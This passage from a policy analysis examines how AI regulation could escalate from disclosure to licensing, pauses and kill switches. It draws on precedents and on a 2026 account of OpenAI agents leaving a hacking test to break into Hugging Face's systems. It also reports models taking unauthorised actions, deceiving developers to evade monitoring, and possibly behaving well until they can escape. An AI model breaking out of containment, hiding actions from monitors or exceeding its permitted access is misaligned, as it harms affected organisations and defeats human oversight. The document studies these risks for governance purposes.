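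| **Disclosure and standards** | Makes developers publish plans, report incidents and meet set requirements | Outsiders can spot problems if they have the facts | Serious harm is plausible and developers know more than officials | Vague plans, or nobody acts on the reports | Fairly easily, by changing the law or the standard |
| **Licensing** | Forbids release or development without approval | Some systems are safe and tests can identify them | Mistakes are hard to reverse and the tests work | A dangerous system passes, or safe ones wait for years | With difficulty, once an agency and licence-holders depend on it |
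| **Capability limit** | Caps computing power, the use of new models in research, or monthly risk | Safety research can keep up if capability grows more slowly | Repairs or tests stop working as models improve | Companies find ways around the measure, or it is set too loosely | Easily on paper, but unused chips allow a sudden jump |
| **Emergency shutdown** | Stops one system | The danger is visible and people still have control | One system has misbehaved or may soon do serious harm | The order comes too late | Easily, if the order states the conditions for ending it |
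| **Pause** | Stops all development of more capable systems for a time | Extra time will help researchers or regulators | Known repairs are failing, a delay would be useful and rivals are far behind or will also stop | Rivals continue, or development restarts too fast | Easily on paper, but chips and ideas build up |
| **Lasting ban** | Forbids some systems with no end date | No available or expected method will make them safe | Safety research has failed repeatedly and offers no likely repair | A poor definition, secret development or loss of safe benefits | With difficulty, because it needs repeal and the ban may block the research that would justify it |

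## Setting the triggers, the authority to act and the way back

Even if a law is meant to tighten as evidence grows, the legislature has to set its first rules before most of the evidence exists. It can start with light rules and tighten them if warning signs appear, or start with strict rules and loosen them as developers show that their systems are safe.

### Who has to prove what

Regulation could start lightly. Under the plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), developers would at first only have to tell the government before a large training run. As AI became more capable, they would also have to submit a risk assessment, and eventually they might need approval for particular runs, as companies already do for rocket launches and some biological experiments.

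Nuclear power is an example of regulation that starts strict. A company needs one permit to build a reactor and another to run it. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes a similar system for AI, in which developers would have to make the case for a model's safety before developing it.

Starting with light rules and starting with strict ones could lead to the same rules in the end, but they have different effects while the evidence is inconclusive. If the rules start light, the government has to show that there is a danger before it can tighten them. Developers carry on until it does, so the main risk is a missed danger. If the rules start strict, developers have to wait until they can show that their systems are safe, so the main risk is a false alarm.

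Many proposals put the burden of proof on developers because, as *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes, they know more about their models than regulators do. This is a good reason to make developers produce the evidence, but a weaker reason to rule against them whenever that evidence is inconclusive, because nobody can prove that even a safe system has no hidden fault. A law that starts strict therefore has to state what proof is enough.

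The best starting point also depends on the country. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) warns that strict, broad rules in Britain could deny people the benefits of AI while doing little to reduce the global risk, but that doing nothing would leave the country with few tools if something went wrong. Such a country has more reason to start with light rules and give a regulator stronger powers in reserve.

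A legislature could also use both approaches at once. Systems no more capable than those already in wide use could start under light rules, while developers of anything stronger would need approval. The law would then need a way to detect when a system had exceeded that level of capability.

### Triggers based on what a model can do

The best-known triggers are if-then commitments. Karnofsky (2024) defines them in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* as promises that a developer will have certain safeguards in place if its model has a certain capability, and will delay the model if the safeguards are not ready. He calls the capability a tripwire. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the developer would have to prevent users from getting this help and thieves from stealing the model's weights. (Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president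 and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.)

People who disagree about the danger can accept the same commitment. Those who expect the capability soon also expect the safeguards soon, while sceptics expect the commitment to require little more than testing.

Most tripwires concern misuse, but some could apply to misalignment. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) includes the ability to automate AI research. The safeguards a commitment might demand include a strong plan to prevent, detect or counter AI that seeks power its developers never meant it to have. Nobody has to settle first whether misalignment is fixable. If it is, developers should eventually be able to produce such a plan and continue. If the danger is intrinsic to capability, they won't be able to, and the commitment will become a pause. But this works only if somebody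 independent judges the plan, and Karnofsky acknowledges that the science needed to do so is young.

Testing whether a model has crossed a tripwire is difficult because nobody can ask novices to build a real weapon, and harmless laboratory substitutes are slow and expensive. Most tests therefore use easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous capability, but passing is only weak evidence that it has it. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that are practical to run. If a model could guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon, the developer should assume that it has probably crossed the tripwire.

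Even hard tests may not stay hard for long. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (2025), Chris Painter, METR's policy director, describes research tasks that METR designed to take a human expert eight hours. Models already did about as well as humans had after two hours. Painter expected it to become harder to argue that a model was safe because it failed a test, and suggested that some triggers might have to use incident reports or data on how people use the models.

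A developer that runs its own tests can game a capability trigger by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities. The trigger can also fire wrongly if a model looks more capable than it is because it has memorised similar tasks. Alaga and Schuett propose in *Coordinated pausing* that when one company's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, every leading developer should pause similar work. They warn that a company that has fallen behind might want to trigger a pause to catch up.

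### Triggers based on incidents

An incident trigger responds to something a system has done. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, wrote an eight-part procedure for deciding which incidents deserve an international response and tried it on ten hand-picked cases. The cases show how a trigger can fail, but not how often. The researchers also looked for similar weaknesses in existing laws.

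A common fault in triggers is that they require harm to have occurred. Under California's SB 53, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. By then the thief may have had the model for months, and the developer may never learn what happened to it. By contrast, countries must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization immediately. Gomez and colleagues would apply the same approach to stolen weights, a developer's loss of control over its model and AI help with weapons of mass destruction.

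SB 53 does have one trigger that requires no harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around its controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. The rule excludes deception in tests designed to produce it. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test of hacking skill, so the exclusion might not have applied, but OpenAI would have been the first to decide whether it did.

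Another fault is judging each incident separately, because many small incidents can add up to a serious one. European financial rules require firms to combine computer failures that share a root cause. A similar rule for AI would also prevent overcounting, since the four 2026 incidents that shared a faulty test set-up would count as one warning instead of four.

Some harms from AI continue without a clear beginning, and for these Gomez and colleagues suggest an approach similar to that of banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and investigate when losses rise above a set tolerance. A regulator could apply this to misalignment by tracking how often models break their limits when they have the chance. If the tolerance were 5 per cent of opportunities, a rise from 3 to 8 per cent would trigger a review even if nobody had been hurt.

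Incident triggers are still a poor defence against a system that behaves well until it can escape. They can also cause a false alarm when a dramatic but harmless failure frightens the public.

### Triggers based on assessed risk

A government could instead tighten the rules when the estimated risk passes a certain level, such as the 17 per cent at which a pause became better than licensing in the earlier example. This trigger can use every type of evidence, including tests, incidents and failed repairs, but whoever makes the estimate controls it. Perez gives the example of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it promise to withhold or withdraw a model if its risks are unacceptable, but each company decides for itself what is acceptable.

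### Rules that tighten gradually

A trigger with a single cut-off gives developers a reason to stay just below it. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators required banks to hold more capital when their lending was riskier and when credit grew unusually fast. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes similar buffers for AI systems that companies use internally. Riskier systems would need more independent audits, stronger isolation and slower deployment.

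The first of Pranav Mehta's three measures estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

effective compute-at-risk = *C* × *A* × *R*,

where *C* is the computing power used to train the model. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1 and compare the model's autonomy and reach with those of the most autonomous and most widely deployed systems so far. The second measure counts the hours that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. An hour with full access to the model counts fully, but an hour with ordinary public access might count as only 0.2, so 1,000 such hours would count as 200. (Hours also count for less if the tester is not independent.) The third measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

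Mehta's proposal would tighten requirements when capability across the industry rose quickly and relax them when it rose slowly. Mehta argues that rules that can relax are more likely to survive a change of government. But slow progress does not make an already dangerous system safe. The proposal partly allows for this by tightening the controls immediately after a worrying test result.

Companies could game the formula by choosing low values for *A* and *R*, just as banks chose favourable assumptions in their own risk models. Under the latest banking rules, a bank cannot use its own calculation to reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 per cent of the standard figure. Mehta suggests standard tables to serve the same purpose for AI.

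The formula has two other weaknesses. First, OpenAI meant the agents that attacked Hugging Face to be isolated, so their reach would have looked close to zero. Mehta would set a minimum *R* for very capable models, but that minimum would have to be high enough to allow for an escape. Second, because *A* is measured relative to the most autonomous system so far, the leading model always scores 1, even if all systems in the industry become twice as autonomous.

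Gradual tightening is most useful if misalignment is a fixable defect, because more testing and stronger isolation should then make a system safer. If the danger comes from capability itself, a developer could meet every requirement and still have a dangerous system.

### How early a trigger must fire

Whatever the trigger measures, the government needs time to respond. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into one scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it published data showing that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, if a rule takes 12 months to enact, the process has to start when the best score is about 14 points below the dangerous level. An agency that already has the authority to act and needs only a month can wait until the score is about 1.2 points below that level.

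Suppose the dangerous level is 200, an invented figure. Nobody knows what the real one would be, or whether a general index like this one tracks the danger closely. The legislature would have to start at 186 and the agency at 198.8. The table shows when each rule would take effect if the forecast of 14 points a year were wrong.

| Actual growth in the index | Rule that takes 12 months to enact | Agency that can act in a month |
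|---|---|---|
| 7 points a year | 12 months too early | 1 month too early |
| 14 points a year | On time | On time |
| 28 points a year | 6 months too late | About 2 weeks too late |

Standing authority therefore reduces the risk of acting too early and of acting too late. A legislature that has to start a year ahead must rely on evidence from weaker models. Its rule will needlessly withhold the benefits of stronger models for a year if progress slows, and will take effect after dangerous systems appear if progress speeds up. Even the agency needs some extra margin, because if it tests models only every three months, its latest result could be 3.5 points out of date.

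A pause also has to leave time to catch anyone who breaks it. The more capable the permitted systems are, the less work a violator has left. At the present rate, a violator would need a year to reach 200 from 186, but only a month from 198.8. If inspectors needed six months to find a secret project, the pause would have to begin at 193 or lower. The last few points may take less time than the first, because stronger models can do more of the research.

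A violator with only a few hidden chips would progress more slowly than the whole industry, so the threshold can be somewhat higher. But if existing models were already above the safe level, the government might have to withdraw them from use, which would be much more disruptive than stopping the next model. So even an agency that can act quickly sometimes has to act before the last month.

### Who can stop a system

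A trigger achieves nothing unless somebody has the power to act on it. Oren Perez, a law professor, studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He had two language models from rival companies independently classify 1,400 incidents, using instructions fixed in advance. After he removed cases in which AI played only a minor part, 1,213 remained. In 972 of them, or about 80 per cent, no person or mechanism stopped the system while it was causing harm.

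People and institutions were responsible for most of the 241 stops. Companies withdrew the system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a stop in 58 and courts did so in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. An automatic cut-off inside the system worked in only 32.

Perez judges that a stop was possible in 632 of the 972 cases without one, but that either legal authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. Among systems that acted with little supervision, however, the technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases. This group is more relevant to misalignment, and it suggests that a law should both require developers to build ways of stopping their systems and give officials the power to use them.

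The study has several limits. The database contains only reported incidents, so stops that prevented harm are less likely to appear in it. If a company withdrew a system after the harm was over, the study did not count that as a stop. The two language models agreed in about 80 per cent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which they had agreed and changed five. His instructions classified deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raises the legal share. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, so the study provides very little evidence about the danger MIRI fears.

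Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only seven with binding requirements about stopping, of which only three, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to a system while it is running. The choice of documents affects the count. Thirteen of the 40 are similar American state laws on companion chatbots, and counting them as one would make it seven out of 28. Nine others are technical standards or voluntary company commitments, which nobody would expect to be binding. Even so, none of the American measures lets an official halt a dangerous model, so officials had to use export controls to suspend two of Anthropic's models in June.

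Stopping an agent can also require several companies to act. The agent's program may run on one company's servers and the model on another's, so shutting down the program leaves the model running, and the program may start again elsewhere. Perez would therefore let the responsible agency give emergency orders to cloud providers and other companies that control the infrastructure.

### Why developers may not report what they see

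Developers usually see a hazard first because they run the tests and can inspect the model. They also have the most to lose from reporting it. Suppose reporting a hazard would lead to a suspension that costs the developer $2 billion, and there is a 10 per cent chance that anyone else would discover it. A developer that cares only about money will report the hazard only if the penalty for hiding it is more than $20 billion. If inspectors and whistleblowers raise the chance of discovery to 80 per cent, that threshold falls to $2.5 billion.

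A trigger that relies on developers' reports therefore needs other sources of information. California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, but New York's RAISE Act does not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends legal protection for outside testers as well as whistleblowers. Hospitals, banks and other users may also notice problems that the developer missed. European law requires them to tell the supplier of a high-risk system about a serious incident before the authorities. Perez would have them tell both at the same time.

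The government can also make reporting less risky for developers. Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame. An AI regulator could likewise promise not to punish a developer for a problem the developer reported promptly, although the regulator would still need the power to suspend a dangerous system.

Reports also have to reach somebody who can act. Developers send them to the Office of Emergency Services in California and, from January, to an office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. Neither state's law specifies what its office should do with a report or gives it the power to stop a model.

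### Automatic triggers and official judgment

An automatic trigger takes effect as soon as somebody confirms that its conditions have been met. Companies know the rules in advance, and officials cannot put off a decision because it is unpopular. But the trigger works only as well as it is worded, and it will take effect even when the cause was obviously a broken test.

Officials can use judgment in such cases, but they may act late. After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft on 11 March and Europe's regulator did so the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Boeing's home regulator, grounded it on 13 March, after the other main aviation authorities.

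Officials may also act too broadly. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon oil-rig disaster, the US government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the order because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued another order with the same effect. Deepwater permits fell sharply, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. If a failure at one AI developer led to a pause for all of them, the others could similarly object that they had been assumed to be as dangerous as the one that failed. The regulator would need to explain why the failure was evidence about the others, for example because they all used the same training method.

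Mehta suggests a compromise called "guided discretion", which banking regulators already use. A public index indicates when to tighten the rules, and officials may depart from it but must explain why. This suits gradual changes. In an emergency, an automatic trigger could impose a short halt, which officials would have a few days to confirm or cancel.

Companies also need a way to challenge a decision. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and would get an answer within five days. It could also take the case to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The order would stay in force while the Secretary reconsidered it, which is sensible if the danger is real. But the bill sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for restarting the system.

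### When a strict rule should end

An expiry date also determines who has the burden of proof. The government has to justify keeping an order that lapses unless officials renew it, while a developer whose permit lapses has to justify carrying on. Some researchers have proposed chips that stop working unless a regulator or manufacturer regularly renews their authorisation.

Perez recommends that emergency orders expire after a short period unless officials show again that the orders are necessary. This protects companies from orders that outlast their purpose. But if the danger is hidden, officials may have no new evidence even though the system is no safer. The FRONTIER Act's requirement for new findings has this weakness. A better rule would let officials renew an order if the developer had not yet met the conditions for restarting.

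The grounding of the 737 MAX shows how restart conditions can work. The FAA required software changes and new pilot training instead of setting a date for the plane's return, and lifted the ban after 20 months. Investigators knew which system had failed, so the regulator could say what a repair had to do. An AI developer may not know why its model misbehaved. If the danger comes from capability itself, there may be no repair to wait for, and a pause with no end date could become a ban that the legislature never voted for. Mehta suggests regular votes on whether to keep the regulator's powers, which would force the legislature to make that choice openly.

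Alaga and Schuett suggest that before a pause ends, the model should have to pass harder and more varied tests than the ones it failed. This makes sense because the developer has had time to train the model on the original tests. They also point out that other companies will want to restart before the one whose model failed. If the companies all use similar methods, the regulator should make the others wait too.

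Some commitments contain an escape clause unrelated to safety, which lets a company stop following its own rules if a less careful rival is about to overtake it. Painter says such a company should at least tell the government and the public that the risk is now intolerably high, and call for the state to intervene. A company can also rewrite a voluntary promise, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause.

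### Why loosening needs a lower threshold

A pause should end at a lower estimated probability of intrinsic danger than the 17 per cent that triggers it, so that small changes in the estimate don't repeatedly start and stop it. If the estimate were 18 per cent in one quarter, then 16, 18 and 15, a government using 17 per cent for both decisions would start and end the pause twice in a year. If it instead ended the pause and returned to licensing only when the estimate fell below 10 per cent, the pause would be continuous.

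The gap is useful because restarting is hard to undo. A second pause could not remove the capabilities that companies had gained after the restart. The government should therefore want stronger evidence before it loosens the rules. To lower the estimate from 17 to 10 per cent, it would need evidence that is about 1.8 times as likely if misalignment is fixable as if the danger is intrinsic. A few months without incidents during a pause would not be enough, because nobody would have been building the stronger systems that might reveal the danger.

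The gap also prolongs a pause after its expected cost has risen above that of licensing. In the earlier example, the difference is 5 − 30*p*, where *p* is the probability of intrinsic danger. It is 0.8 at 14 per cent and 2 at 10 per cent. If the pause ended only below 1 per cent, the difference would reach 4.7, almost the full extra cost of a false alarm. The gap should therefore be only as wide as is needed to prevent repeated stops and starts.

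Between the two thresholds, a government would keep whichever policy it began with. At an estimate of 14 per cent, one government could have licensing and another a pause, although both had the same evidence. The law could limit this effect by requiring a fresh decision if the estimate stayed between 10 and 17 per cent for a year.

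## How escalation schemes have worked in practice

Biologists in the 1970s stopped some of their own genetic experiments, then loosened the rules as evidence came in. Since 1991, US law has required bank regulators to get stricter as a bank weakens. The closest equivalents in AI are one company's promise to pause and the improvised response to the Hugging Face attack. In the genetics and banking cases, a false alarm means acting too strictly, and a missed danger means acting too late or too weakly.

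| | Recombinant DNA | Bank capital law | Anthropic's policy | Response to Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First sign** | A planned experiment with a tumour virus | A bank's capital falls | A model nears a set level of capability | Agents break into an outside company |
| **Trigger agreed beforehand?** | No | Yes, in law | Yes, but the company could rewrite it | No |
| **What people did** | Halted some experiments, then allowed most of them under containment | Restrict the bank, then close it | Added safeguards, then dropped the promise to pause | Short company pauses, a voluntary accord, bills and a lawsuit |
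| **How long it took** | A year from warning to moratorium, two more to official guidelines | 90 days to close a bank at the lowest level, after a long decline | Safeguards after 20 months, promise dropped after 29 | A month to the first company pause, no federal law by early December |
| **Main error risked** | False alarm | Missed danger | Missed danger | Missed danger |

### A moratorium that evidence ended

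In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in hamsters, and another biologist, Robert Pollack, warned Berg that the altered bacteria might infect people. Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found an easy way to make recombinant DNA, which combines DNA from different species. Scientists at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the danger, although nobody had fallen ill.

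In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but biologists seem to have complied.

The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume under containment, with more secure laboratories and weaker bacteria for the riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines banned several kinds of experiment, and researchers who broke them could lose their grants.

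Scientists then tested the danger directly. A government team put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into the gut bacterium and fed the altered bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Other work found that the standard laboratory strain survived poorly in the gut. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in January 1979, and within a few years most experiments needed little more than ordinary care.

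With hindsight, the danger was much smaller than Berg and his colleagues had feared. The moratorium disrupted little research because it was short and covered only two kinds of experiment, but the guidelines disrupted more. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its work to a high-security laboratory in England. The biotechnology company Genentech succeeded before them using synthetic DNA, which the guidelines did not cover.

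This is the best precedent for starting with strict rules, but AI lacks some of the conditions that made it work. Most of the biologists depended on a few public funders and had no products to sell, so waiting seven months did not threaten anyone's business. The evidence was also easier to trust, because a bacterium cannot recognise a test and behave differently.

### A trigger that fired too late

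In the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings and loan associations, which took deposits and made home loans, stay open, hoping they would recover. Some owners gambled with insured deposits, and taxpayers eventually paid more than $120 billion. Regulators had often known that the lenders were in trouble, so Congress removed much of the regulators' discretion to delay action.

The 1991 law sorts banks into five groups by their capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. A bank that falls into the third group must limit its growth and submit a plan to rebuild its capital. If its capital falls to 2 per cent of its assets, regulators normally have 90 days to close it or put it under official control.

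The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the law in 2011. Bank failures in the financial crisis had cost the deposit insurance fund almost $60 billion. Every bank that failed after going through the process because of low capital had caused the fund a loss. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through the process.

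The GAO explained that capital is a lagging indicator. Suppose a bank has $100 million in assets and $5 million in capital, but $4 million of its loans will never be repaid. Until it writes them off, it reports capital of 5 per cent and looks healthy. Its true capital is $1 million, or about 1 per cent, already below the level at which regulators should close it. Risky lending and poor management usually show up earlier, so the GAO recommended that regulators consider adding earlier triggers.

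Regulators later raised some of the ratios but kept capital as the trigger. Silicon Valley Bank was still in the top capital group in March 2023, when its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day and it failed the next.

An AI trigger has the same fault if it requires deaths or property damage, or if it relies on a figure that the developer calculates. An automatic rule is still useful because it sets a deadline for officials to act. The law should let them act earlier on other evidence, as bank regulators can.

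### A promise made by one competitor

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would require. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

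The milder part of the scheme worked. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025, it switched on the stricter safeguards for models that might need them, without waiting for proof.

Anthropic's promise to pause was always weaker than it sounded because it had an escape clause. The original clause said the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this to cover any rival that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have had to make a serious effort to get the US government to regulate.

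On 24 February 2026 the company removed the promise. One reason it gave was that nobody could tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but stronger models were available before the trial ended.

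Anthropic's other reasons were that the federal government had done little about AI safety and that one company might be unable to provide the highest safeguards by itself. The research organisation RAND had judged that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead. Williams and Freund report that the old policy gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could force it to pause.

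The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company promises to keep its existing safeguards, publish a risk report every three to six months, and set public goals for safety, which it calls non-binding. It will also try to match a rival's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

Williams and Freund fear that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the public and the government that the company thought the danger was serious. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable but defends the release would not have the same effect. The company also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, with outside review only in narrow circumstances. Other critics say Anthropic's employees had assured them that the policy was binding. They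 also say a commitment is worthless if a company can rewrite it when it becomes inconvenient.

Williams and Freund still mildly favour the change, because they think admitting that a promise is unrealistic is better than leaving in place one that the company would break. They add that if the real problem is competition, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation. Since then, Amodei has proposed mandatory testing, in June, and limits on the pace of development, in September and November.

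Competition is the strongest of Anthropic's reasons for dropping the pause. Uncertainty about a threshold doesn't justify dropping it, because uncertainty is a reason for caution, which is how the company treated it in May 2025. Competition does change whether a company can afford to pause. Suppose a pause would cost a developer $10 billion if its rival carried on but only $1 billion if the rival had to stop as well. If breaking a public promise to pause would cost the developer $3 billion in lost trust, it would keep the promise only if the rival also had to stop.

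A law could make the developer pause alone only if the penalty for breaking the pause were more than $7 billion. The highest fine in the AI Kill Switch Act is $20 million a day, so it would take 350 days to reach that amount. In this example, an order that applied to both companies would need no fine.

### Triggers that nobody wrote

Some people who want a pause argue that developers should honour the commitments a careful person would have written in 2020. One such commitment might have been to stop development if AI systems deceived people or pretended to share their developers' goals, and to resume only after safety researchers had agreed on a remedy and developers had applied it. AI models have since deceived people, so by this argument development should already have stopped.

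The argument is a useful check on standards that slip as models improve, because people can get used to behaviour they would once have found alarming without any new evidence that it is harmless. But anyone who writes a trigger afterwards can choose one they know models have met and leave out others they have not, such as an AI causing mass deaths.

Early triggers can also be wrong. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared people would use the model to produce disinformation. It released the full version nine months later, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. A trigger written in 2020 might have treated similar models as far more dangerous than they were. The proposed pause also has no clear end, since safety researchers may never agree.

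A fairer test would use triggers that companies actually wrote. Anthropic's old policy set a trigger for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher working remotely for the company. If a model had reached it, Anthropic would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The February version replaced this with a much higher threshold, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. An outside assessor could check whether current models meet the old threshold and, if they do, ask Anthropic for the explanation it once promised.

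### From a disclosure to an accord

When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July 2026, nobody had agreed in advance what an attack by a developer's own agents should lead to. The main responses came in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible, and Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing models before release | None unless Congress passes the bill |
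| 23 July | Lieu and Moran introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | None unless Congress passes it |
| 4 August | AI companies agree at the White House to let the government review new models | Voluntary |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training | The company's own decision |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown, which Trump soon rejects | None |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models | The company's own decision |
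| 29 September | Trump and six companies sign an accord on safety controls | Voluntary |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | A court could order a remedy |
| 30 November | Amodei announces that Anthropic has delayed its next model | The company's own decision |

The first bills came quickly. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes Warner's bill as a framework for testing models before deployment, with voluntary incident reporting. In the same month, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they were asking for preparation, not yet a slowdown.

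The problem also extended beyond one company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by Anthropic in July, Meta in August and Google in September that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

Companies could act faster than Congress. OpenAI's August pause came about a month after the first disclosure, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). The September pause had a clearer trigger. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It now trains its strongest models without a live connection, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

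Anthropic also paused some of its training after its models took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. This condition was sensible, but Anthropic set it and decided when a team had met it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step. He wanted a slowdown that was predictable, that others could verify and that covered every leading company.

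Amodei asked for something like this on 12 September, with support from rival companies. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump refused, saying "whoever wins AI wins". ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* adds that Trump called the whole thing a conspiracy. China's *Global Times* newspaper described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Each government in effect used the other as a reason not to slow down.

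Seventeen days after Amodei's essay, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) sets out the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an outside auditor to assess them, and have an independent board committee ensure that problems get fixed.

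The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalties and does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up one of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". The accord also contains no trigger, so a company could follow all four steps and never have to slow down.

Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the companies are letting evaluators in but not giving them full access, partly because that would expose valuable secrets. The concern is legitimate, but restricting access leaves the companies to decide what the evaluators may see.

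### What has become law

None of the federal bills introduced after the disclosure had become law by early December. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported on 4 December that Congress had no clear consensus on what a final law would include. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But lawmakers still disagree about whether federal rules should override state ones.

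California sued OpenAI without needing a new law. The state regards the attack as a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The case is close to the kind of near miss that Weil wants courts to make developers pay for. A court will probably take much longer to decide it than developers take to build their next models.

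Many opponents of new rules think a false alarm is the greater risk. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said that, by most accounts, the system was directed to do something and did it. METR's evidence on the agents' own reasoning makes this hard to accept. Thierer's stronger objection is that a legal minimum may become the most that companies do, when they might otherwise have competed to be safer.

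### A kill switch that might not have applied

Lieu and Moran cited the attack when they announced their bill, but Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the posted draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. It is therefore unfair to call the bill a knee-jerk reaction, and the date may also explain why the bill fits the attack so badly.

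The government could issue an emergency order only after a "covered incident". The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lists four kinds:

- A system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- It hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
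- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The OpenAI agents' conduct seems to match the last of these. But all four count only if they happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system deliberately to find its faults), and the agents were taking a test of hacking skill. OpenAI could argue that everything the agents did was part of the test. The government could reply that the bill describes red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. The bill does not define "other structured testing", so a court could agree with either side.

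A second gap is that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others. An order might therefore have applied to the few agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, and left the rest running.

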